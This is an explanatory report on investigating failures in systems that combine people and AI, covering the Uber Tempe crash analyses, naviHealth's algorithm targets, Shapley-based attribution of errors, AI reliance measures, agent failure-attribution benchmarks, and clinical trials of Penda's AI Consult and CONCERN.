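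The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the failings of Uber and Arizona, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. CAST doesn't rank causes this way. The ranking made little difference to the remedies, because all six of the NTSB's recommendations went to organisations. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on.

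### What AcciMap and FRAM add

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash, including CAST, to find one that a British road investigation body could use. Two of the other methods approach the system differently from CAST.

AcciMap, which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a chart of causes arranged by level of society. Government is near the top, equipment and surroundings are at the bottom, and arrows connect the causes across levels. To analyse the crash of Uber's automated car, Stanton and colleagues first listed 19 people and organisations that could have influenced it, then charted 39 decisions, actions and events. One line of explanation runs from the lack of international standards for testing automated cars, through the absence of technical guidance for Uber, to how Uber designed the operator's job.

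AcciMap can easily include causes outside anyone's chain of command. A strip of brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath and lay on a direct route to a homeless shelter. Signs prohibited crossing there, but people may ignore a small sign to avoid a long detour. The NTSB described the paving but did not include it in its findings. One potential recommendation from the AcciMap was to fence off such places.

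Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level from equipment to government. The CAST analysis also included the paving, so AcciMap's advantage over CAST here was mostly ease of use. AcciMap had a larger advantage over the other six methods. For example, a fault tree explains an event as a combination of immediate failures, and the fault tree for this crash did not include the missing regulations.

In Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst lists the functions that the work requires, such as classifying an object or watching the road, and examines how each one normally varies. Many drivers glance away for a moment without harm, and slow classification of an object does no harm if the driver is looking ahead. The analyst then looks for combinations of these ordinary variations that are dangerous together, which a list of separate faults would miss.

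The Tempe analysis found that 7 of the 13 functions did not work as safe operation required. The result is close to an ordinary list of failures, and it leaves out government and regulators. A FRAM analysis that also used recordings of uneventful trips could show how often operators looked down, and whether their glances grew longer as they got used to a car that drove itself without trouble.

The *RCIP Feasibility Study* reports that AcciMap scored best overall and that the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, chose it for a trial. But the researchers scored the methods themselves, and they acknowledge that AcciMap's good result on some criteria is unsurprising because those criteria came from Rasmussen's own work.

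The comparison also shows how much any method depends on the facts available. Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary report and news stories and described the road as unlit. The potential recommendations included "Improve highway lighting". The NTSB later reported that street lighting illuminated the road and that police found five of the six nearby lights working. The CAST analysis by Stanton and colleagues concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback, but the NTSB had not yet reported that Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators.

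### nH Predict and the 1% target

Managers can also restrict decisions that staff formally make. naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' rehabilitation after hospital on behalf of insurers. Its nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need that care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that naviHealth's case managers had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, which the company later narrowed to 1%.

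One percent of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. A case manager could then allow one patient an extra week only if other stays were shorter. The unsafe control action would be to end a patient's cover too early. This could happen even if the algorithm were fairly accurate and the case manager could see that the patient was not ready to go home.

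The target would also distort the feedback. A manager who checks how closely stays match the estimates will learn only whether staff followed the algorithm, because its estimates will appear more accurate as staff follow it more closely. Falls, deaths and readmissions to hospital would be much better evidence of whether the algorithm was right.

UnitedHealth has replied that staff do not use the tool to decide coverage. It says the tool is a guide to help inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true of the official procedure even if the target influenced which stays case managers questioned. Company records of how stays changed when the target narrowed from 3% to 1% could help show whether it did.

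Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in 2023. They alleged that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not a reliable error rate for all denials. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claim go ahead. The plan's documents stated that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the insurer broke that promise.

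### Would another analyst find the same causes?

Suppose two analysts each list ten causes of the same accident, and six causes appear on both lists. They have named 14 causes in total and agree on 43% of them. Researchers could measure this agreement by giving several analysts the same evidence and having them work separately. They seem to have rarely done so, since Stanton and colleagues found little or no information on the reliability of most of the eight methods. Their own study can't provide this information, because one team carried out all eight analyses.

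In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and FRAM to a generic company developing frontier AI. They accept that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to checking. That defence is reasonable if the analysts write down their reasons and someone checks them, but it is weaker when a company analyses its own product and publishes only the conclusion.

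In the Avola study, city staff mostly added political bodies to the map, while the civil society advisers added complaint channels and questioned the risk assessments. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them called a map of systems "a completely different way of thinking" from their own, which starts with the person affected. The map would have looked quite different if only one of these groups had taken part.

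For the Tempe crash, the NTSB and Stanton's team both identified the Volvo's disabled automatic braking, the distracted operator working alone and weak regulation. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but the analyses were not independent because Stanton's team had read the NTSB's preliminary report.

A shared list of categories could improve agreement among analysts. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) provides one for AcciMap, with definitions and examples. However, analysts using fixed categories may overlook a cause that fits none of them. Comparing analysts' recommendations may also be more useful than comparing their lists of causes. One analyst might write "operator overloaded" and another "no second operator", but both would probably recommend putting a second person in the car.

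### Where should the search stop?

STPA can turn up more hazards than anyone can deal with. Hong and colleagues tried a version of it on a simple app that recommends walking trails, with help from GPT-4o. They identified 20 groups of people and organisations with an interest in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged similar hazards to get 50, then designed safeguards for three of them, although the method gave no rule for stopping there.

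Accident analysis also needs a rule for when to stop tracing causes. Uber was testing in Arizona partly because California had revoked its cars' registrations in a permit dispute, after which Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test there. An analyst could then ask why states compete for technology companies. A practical rule is to stop at the last person or organisation that could realistically make a change, and to record any causes beyond that point. Arizona could have introduced an approval process, so it belongs in the analysis. Competition between states may be just as real a cause, but an accident investigator has nobody to send a recommendation to.

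This rule favours causes that are easy to fix, so an analyst could use it to avoid awkward ones. When a company investigates its own accident, the search may end just below the board of directors. An outside investigator is less likely to stop there.

### Hindsight

An investigator can partly correct for hindsight by asking what people knew at the time. Uber knew that its system was experimental and could fail, which is why it put an operator in the car. It also had recordings of the operators. The NTSB's criticism of the company's oversight is therefore justified even without knowledge of the crash.

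The case against the city over the brick paving is weaker. Records for the previous ten years listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road. The city replaced the paving with rocks after the crash, but a planner who reviewed the road in 2017 would have had little reason to do so.

STPA largely avoids hindsight because the analyst doesn't know what will go wrong. But it doesn't show which scenarios are likely. The Avola analysis describes how a caseworker could approve a wrong recommendation, which might happen every day or almost never. The city would have to count these approvals to find out how often they happen.

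### Does anyone remain responsible?

A chart with 39 causes can make it seem that nobody in particular was at fault. A company might be glad to see its decision as one box among many, especially since the chart doesn't show how much each cause mattered. The NTSB avoids the issue by leaving it to others to assign blame, but the public and the victim's family may reasonably want to know who was at fault.

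A control structure can help here by showing how unequal people's power was. Uber could have kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, employed a second operator and watched the recordings, and any of these might have saved the pedestrian's life. The operator controlled only her own attention and, at the last moment, the car. Uber had given her a job so tedious that people tend to stop paying attention, but she was still responsible for watching the road. CAST cannot settle how severely to judge her for failing to do so, which is a moral and legal question.

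## Measuring how much of the error each part contributes

A chart of causes can show that a typing error, a low score and a busy doctor all played a part in a failure, but not how much difference each one made. Researchers estimate that with counterfactual substitution, in which they replace one part of the system with a correct version, either in the real system or in a model of it, and count how many failures disappear.

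An investigator on the invented ward could take the records of 50 patients who got worse despite a low score, correct the breathing rates, and rerun the software. If 12 of the patients now get a high score, typing errors account for 12 of the 50 low scores. They probably account for fewer than 12 of the bad outcomes, because a doctor told of a high score might still have come too late.

### Repairing a captioning system one part at a time

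*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes captions for photographs using three parts that run in sequence. A visual detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the photograph. A language model turns those words into 500 likely sentences without seeing the photograph. A reranker then picks the sentence that fits the photograph best.

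The researchers paid online workers to judge the captions for 1,000 photographs, and 57.8% were satisfactory. Workers then corrected the output of one part at a time. They added or removed words on the detector's list, marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the later parts as usual and had workers judge the new captions.

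| Part that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The complete set of corrections cost $1,850, probably much less than it would cost to build a better detector and then find out whether it helped.

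The language model's gain was small partly because of how the researchers defined a correct version. Workers could remove its bad sentences but not write better ones, so the 1.5 points measure only the benefit of filtering. A language model that wrote good sentences might have helped much more. Some failures also remained after every correction. For example, the system could not properly caption a photograph of a guitar because "guitar" was not in its vocabulary.

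### Why a better part can make the whole worse

In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting only the detector's list of activities reduced satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the better input clearly did not bring the expected improvement.

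Later parts of a system may also have adapted to an earlier fault. Suppose the ward's software scores patients with lung disease too low, and the nurses have learned to phone the doctor about them even when the score is only "medium". If the developers correct the scores without telling anyone, the nurses will phone about too many patients.

A part can therefore be faulty even if replacing it alone doesn't improve the system. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would need to be paired with a more capable language model. Testing combinations of repairs can reveal this kind of dependence.

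### Why the contributions do not add up

In the captioning study, the three separate gains total 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. The match is often much worse.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a reviewer catches 60, so 40 get through. A perfect model would remove all 40, and so would a perfect reviewer. Their separate contributions add up to 80, twice the number of errors that got through, because perfecting either part is enough to remove them all.

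The four-step alert, in which a record, a model, a nurse and a doctor each lose some patients, has the opposite problem. Making both the model and the nurses' relaying perfect helps 29.2 more patients per 100, about 3 more than the separate gains of 7.6 and 18.4 combined. This is because the perfect model produces extra flags, and more of them reach a doctor if nurses relay them all.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint gain in both situations. The analyst considers every possible order of repairing the parts, records how much each repair adds to the gain, and averages the results for each part.

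| Order of repair | First example: model | First example: reviewer | Alert: model | Alert: relaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 40 | 0 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Model second | 0 | 40 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 20 | 20 | 9.2 | 20.0 |

The shares now add up to the joint gain, which is 40 errors in the first example and 29.2 patients in the second. For any number of parts n, the share of part j is

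share of j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of parts that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the gain from repairing those parts. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of repair orders in which exactly the parts in S come before j.

An analyst needs the result of every combination of repairs, which means 16 combinations for four parts and 1,024 for ten. The shares also depend on which parts the analyst lists. If the list includes all four steps of the alert, the joint gain is 57.2 patients, made up of 7.2 for the record, 11.0 for the model, 23.9 for relaying and 15.1 for the doctor. The model's share rises from 9.2 to 11.0, although the model is the same.

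### What a share means

A Shapley share is an average over the possible orders of repair, so it may not match the number of errors that any actual repair removes. In the first example, each part has a share of 20 errors, but whichever part is repaired first would remove 40 and the second would remove none.

A hospital that can afford only one repair should compare the gain from each repair alone with its cost. Suppose a perfect model costs £10,000 a year and perfect relaying costs £50,000. For each £10,000 spent, the model would help 7.6 more patients per 100, and relaying would help 3.7 more. The model would be better value, although it accounts for less than half as much of the loss as relaying does. Real repairs are rarely perfect, so the hospital should base the comparison on the improvement it realistically expects from each one.

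A part's share of the error doesn't measure blame. Nurses may fail to relay flags because managers have given them too many patients. If the analyst added staffing to the list of parts, some of the share assigned to relaying would probably move to staffing. Blame also depends on what people knew and could have done, which the calculation doesn't include.

### Following AI too often, or in the wrong cases

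A similar comparison can divide the loss within a single part, the person's choice between their own answer and the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in that kind of case, but not which one is right.

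In an invented example, nurses and the software disagree about whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor, so exactly one of them is right about each patient. The software is right for 80% of the 60 surgical patients and 30% of the 40 patients with lung disease. The nurses follow the software for 50 of the surgical patients and 20 of the lung patients. Within each group, they are equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong.

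| Quantity | How the decisions are made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | Always follow the software, or always the nurse, whichever is better (here the software) | 60 |
| Benchmark, R | Follow the software for all surgical patients and the nurse for all lung patients | 76 |
| Benchmark at the nurses' rate, Rm | Follow the software 70 times, as the nurses did, but choose the best 70 | 72 |
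| Actual performance, B | Follow the software for 50 surgical and 20 lung patients | 62 |

The most that combining the two could add is Δ = R − R₀, or 16 correct decisions. The framework expresses both losses as fractions of Δ:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ = (76 − 72) / 16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ = (72 − 62) / 16 = 62.5%

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide. The nurses made 14 fewer correct decisions than the benchmark, four because they followed the software too often and ten because they followed it for the wrong patients. Telling the nurses to be more sceptical would address the reliance loss, while a note on the screen that the software is unreliable for lung patients would address the larger discrimination loss.

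Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual. It means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would when the person's answer and the AI's differ. People can therefore follow the AI at the right rate and still accept many wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but found that this caused little of the loss in performance and that most of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

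In the second experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing whether people and AI could do better together.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is another reason to be cautious about requiring staff to commit to an answer first.

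The framework requires knowing what the person answered before seeing the AI's answer, which few workplaces record. It also treats the decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a doctor who settles on a dose between her own and the software's.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every case is unique, a benchmark calculated from the same data in effect has the right answers built in, so people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both an upper and a lower estimate. Their main results use the upper estimate, but they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

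### When one decision changes the later ones

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, and changing one may change later ones. Suppose an AI recommends treatment C, the clinician agrees and the patient dies. A simulation shows that the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. E may be the better treatment, or the clinician might have found it so strange that they overruled it and chose something else that worked.

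*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities by comparing three versions of events. In the first, the AI recommends E, and the analyst notes what the clinician does from then on. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI recommends what it actually recommended, but the clinician acts as in the first version. The difference in outcome between the third and the second is the part of the effect that works through the clinician.

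*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, a later paper by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), divides the total effect of a changed action into parts. The test case is a simulation of sepsis treatment. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient is alive after 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

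In one failed run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead chosen vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The paper divides this effect with the formula

total effect = effect through later decisions − reverse state-specific effect

For the first term, the analyst lets the clinician and the AI respond to the switch but keeps the switch from directly affecting the patient. The chance of success is then 0.374. The reverse state-specific effect is the change in that chance when the direct effect is removed, 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. Subtracting this from 0.374 gives the total effect of 0.82. So 54.4% of the effect came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through later decisions.

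The researchers use Shapley averaging to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI. It is the only rule that meets their four conditions, which include that the shares add up and that an agent who makes no difference has a share of zero. It assigns 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's later responses and 19.1% to the clinician's. Measuring the two separately would have been unreliable. Among 8,728 alternative actions in simulated runs that had failed, the clinician's and AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

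Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to assign blame. If a clinician is expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. The excluded 26.5% is a calculated effect, but whether the clinician should have foreseen the AI's response is a moral judgement.

The method can also make a passive reviewer seem unimportant. As the simulated clinician became more trusting, the share of the effect that worked through the clinician's later decisions fell. It reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, because that clinician would have approved any recommendation. Replacing a passive reviewer with a careful one could still prevent many failures, so an investigator should probably calculate the effect of that change too.

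### The assumptions behind "would have"

Suppose half of all patients recover with treatment C and half recover with treatment E. A patient received C and died. If the same patients recover with either treatment, E would not have saved this patient. If E works for exactly the patients for whom C fails, E would certainly have saved this patient. The recovery rates are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from data on recovery which is true.

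The sepsis calculations therefore need causal assumptions. One is that the unmeasured chance factors behind each decision and each change in the patient are independent of one another. This assumption would fail if a doctor noticed something that wasn't in the record, such as grey skin, and it influenced both her choice and the patient's recovery.

The other assumption is noise monotonicity. Roughly, the possible results have a fixed ranking, and more of the hidden chance factor never moves a result down it, whichever treatment the patient gets. In the example, the same half would then recover with either treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real situations often violate such assumptions and suggest reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single figure.

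### Finding the failed step automatically

Software made of several AI agents usually keeps a complete log of what each agent did, so another model can read the log and look for the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents and had three experts label the agent and step responsible for each failure.

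They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they take the earliest. The origin of an error may not be decisive. For example, if the ward's doctor would have been too busy to come, correcting the breathing rate alone would not have saved the patient.

The labelling took the experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o did much worse, naming the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time.

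Results have since improved. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that filters out irrelevant parts of the log. On the same set of failures, it identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the step 50.0% of the time. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, and newer models still missed it in about half.

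These scores measure agreement with a label, which may not identify a step that would be useful to correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a rerun can confirm a decisive step in 0% to 87.4% of failures, depending on the benchmark. If few failures have such a step, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step can then score very well without using the log's contents.

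*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis works, without using labels. In its simulated online shop, AI agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When an agent fails, another model reads the log and proposes a replacement for one action. Five times, the researchers restore the shop to its state just before that action, insert the new one and let the original agent continue. They also rerun the step five times with the agent's original action.

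The second set of reruns is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on another try. When the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. The score for a diagnosis is therefore the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the old one.

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, five of which no model solved. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step had gone wrong, but ranked only eighth at repairing the failures. Although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, agreeing about a cause and finding a repair seem to be different abilities.

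### What carries over to systems with people

An investigator can rerun the ward's software with the correct breathing rate, but she can't rerun the nurse's actions at half past two. She can only estimate what the doctor would probably have done after hearing a high score.

She could estimate it by playing the nurse's phone call for 40 other doctors, with the high score for 20 of them and the original low score for the other 20. Suppose 15 of the first group and 6 of the second say they would come at once. The higher score then raises the share who say so by 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%. Without the second group, she might have credited the higher score with all 75%. Rerunning the original action in the simulated shop prevents the same mistake. Doctors may also act differently on a busy night than they say they would.

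Totals of the failures each part caused are likely to be more reliable than judgments about single failures. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, although they were often wrong about individual failures. A hospital could use such totals to decide what to repair first, but it should not discipline a nurse because a program attributed an error with one patient to her.

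A model that explains failures well afterwards may be a poor choice for preventing them. In the simulated shop, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read the whole log, but only 30.6 on the same runs when it had to step in during the work without knowing how the run would end. Canale and Soulis compared four models in this way and found a clear gap only for this one, so other models may not have the same weakness.

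A ward differs from a system of AI agents most in what gets recorded. The agents' logs contain nearly everything they exchange, but the ward's record leaves out the folded sheet and the distance to the computer trolley. An analyst who works only from the record will divide the whole loss among the typing, the software and the staff, and attribute none of it to the distance to the trolley.

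## Testing the whole system before and during use

A hospital can look for many of these failures before patients depend on the software. It needs more than one kind of test, because each reveals only some sources of error.

| Stage | Error origins it can reveal | Error origins it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on local data: run the model on the hospital's own past records | Poor predictions for local patients; wrong units; inputs that contain a doctor's suspicion, if the records keep their times | Late or missing entries that someone has since filled in; anything staff do with the output |
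| Silent trial: run the model on live data while nobody in the workplace sees its output | Missing and late inputs; the number of alerts; slow or failed responses | How people respond; the work that alerts create |
| Simulation with staff, such as Joint Activity Testing | Misleading displays; over-reliance and under-reliance; confusing handovers | How often these happen on a busy shift |
| Limited live use: a few wards or staff use the tool with close support | Workarounds; ignored alerts; advice that comes too late | Rare harms; whether patients do better than without the tool |
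| Randomised trial: chance decides which staff or wards get the tool | Whether the whole system improves results | Which part made the difference, unless the trial varies or measures the parts; rare harms |
| Continued monitoring after the rollout | Changes in patients, staff, skills or the model; some rare failures | What would have happened without the tool; errors nobody records |

On the invented ward, a silent trial would have shown breathing rates arriving in batches, a sign that staff were typing them in late. It would also have given the number of alerts per hour, which managers need to plan staffing. But that number can change once staff see the alerts, because they may learn to avoid triggering them.

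### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open, and the officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

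*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed and tested the tool. The first version gave advice only when someone clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change. Checking the quality of the advice would not have revealed this problem.

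From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, choosing the clinicians effectively at random. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

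During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool often responded too slowly. It had slowed down as simultaneous requests increased, and engineers had to rewrite its code to get the average response time under three seconds. A silent trial at full scale would probably have exposed this earlier, since silent requests put the same load on the software.

In that month, 35% to 40% of visits in the group with the tool ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the software ran silently. In March, Penda began actively supporting the clinicians who had the tool. Skilled users coached their colleagues, managers explained the tool's strengths and limits, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

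| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance, but the later ones were statistically significant. The published figures imply that after support began, the doctors who rated the visits found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% of visits without it. So the tool helped, but nearly half of the visits with it still had a treatment error that the raters considered clinically meaningful.

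Korom and colleagues credit the active support for much of the improvement. This is plausible, but Penda had also made the software faster and revised its instructions during the first month. To separate these effects, Penda could have given the faster software to every clinician in the group and coached only half of them. The support also seems to have missed the least engaged clinicians, because the tenth of clinicians with the most unresolved alerts did worse towards the end.

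The ratings may overstate the improvement in care because the doctors rated notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in recording the patient's history. Some clinicians may have done the same examination as before but written more down. Pressure to clear red alerts could encourage this, much as naviHealth's target could encourage staff to follow its algorithm. The doctors rating the notes also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29).

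Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At those speeds, a clinician working without a break would see 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6, so a busy clinic might gain accuracy but have longer queues.

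OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The authors included employees of both OpenAI, which supplied the model, and Penda, which ran the clinics. The raters weren't told which group each note came from, which limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings, but independent researchers would still need to confirm the results.

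### A later trial at the same clinics

A more independent team ran a randomised trial of AI Consult at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that 52 clinical officers had the tool, 51 did not, and 9,691 patients enrolled. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

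The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

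WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That wording is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but 9% of those without it.

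The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in its control group may have used AI Consult that spring and kept habits they learned from it. That would make the groups more alike.

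Independent Kenyan doctors rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The doctors considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Refusals can account for at most 232 of those 716 cases, so the doctors must also have objected to many decisions to follow the advice only in part. Clinicians seem to have often relied on the tool too little, even though it showed them the alerts directly.

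Harmful advice may be more common than staff reports suggest. In the earlier study, staff filed 12 safety reports, and none described advice from AI Consult that had actively caused harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a separate safety study of a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A hospital that relies on staff reports would probably miss most bad advice.

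### CONCERN, a warning system that learns from nurses

CONCERN uses the way nurses record their observations to predict which hospital patients are deteriorating. A worried nurse may check a patient more often or add a comment to a measurement. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that colleagues rarely read these comments, although a nurse's concern can be a valid reason to act before the patient's vital signs change. CONCERN searches the electronic record for these signs of worry and shows the patient's predicted risk to the whole care team.

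*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial that would randomise groups of patients in ordinary hospital care. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. The year-long trial randomised hospital units in two American health systems and covered more than 60,000 hospital stays. At any given time, patients in units with CONCERN had about a 36% lower risk of death than those in other units (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). They also had the shorter stays and lower risk of sepsis already described.

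The fall in deaths supports the earlier suggestion that patients in these units went to intensive care more often because staff recognised serious illness sooner. The trial cannot confirm that explanation, because the units with CONCERN received the prediction, the display and any extra discussion between nurses and doctors together. The prediction may have given staff new information. Alternatively, seeing that a nurse was worried may have made doctors respond to concerns they had previously overlooked. If so, just showing doctors the nurses' comments might achieve much of the benefit.

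A trial could test this by giving one group of units CONCERN, another the nurses' comments without a score, and a third neither. It could also measure the time from each rise in risk to the doctor's first visit. Without such evidence, another hospital would not know which parts of CONCERN it needed to copy.

Because CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour as an input, it will have less information about apparently low-risk patients if nurses come to trust the score and check those patients less often. A shortage of nurses or a new form could have the same effect, so the hospital should monitor how nurses record observations as well as how accurate the predictions are.

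### What to record so that a failure can be reconstructed

In the first Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts. The researchers could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet track acknowledgements or make red alerts reliably visible. The cause could therefore have been a display fault or a clinician's decision to ignore the advice, and these need different fixes.

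| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The input as it stood when the model ran | Someone may correct the record later |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and its cut-offs | Changing any of these can change the output |
| The output as the screen displayed it, including "low risk" or no alert | The person may have seen less than the model produced |
| Who saw the output, and when | An alert on an unattended screen cannot change a decision |
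| What the person did next, and when | A correct decision may have come too late |
| The reason for any override | The person may have had information the model lacked |

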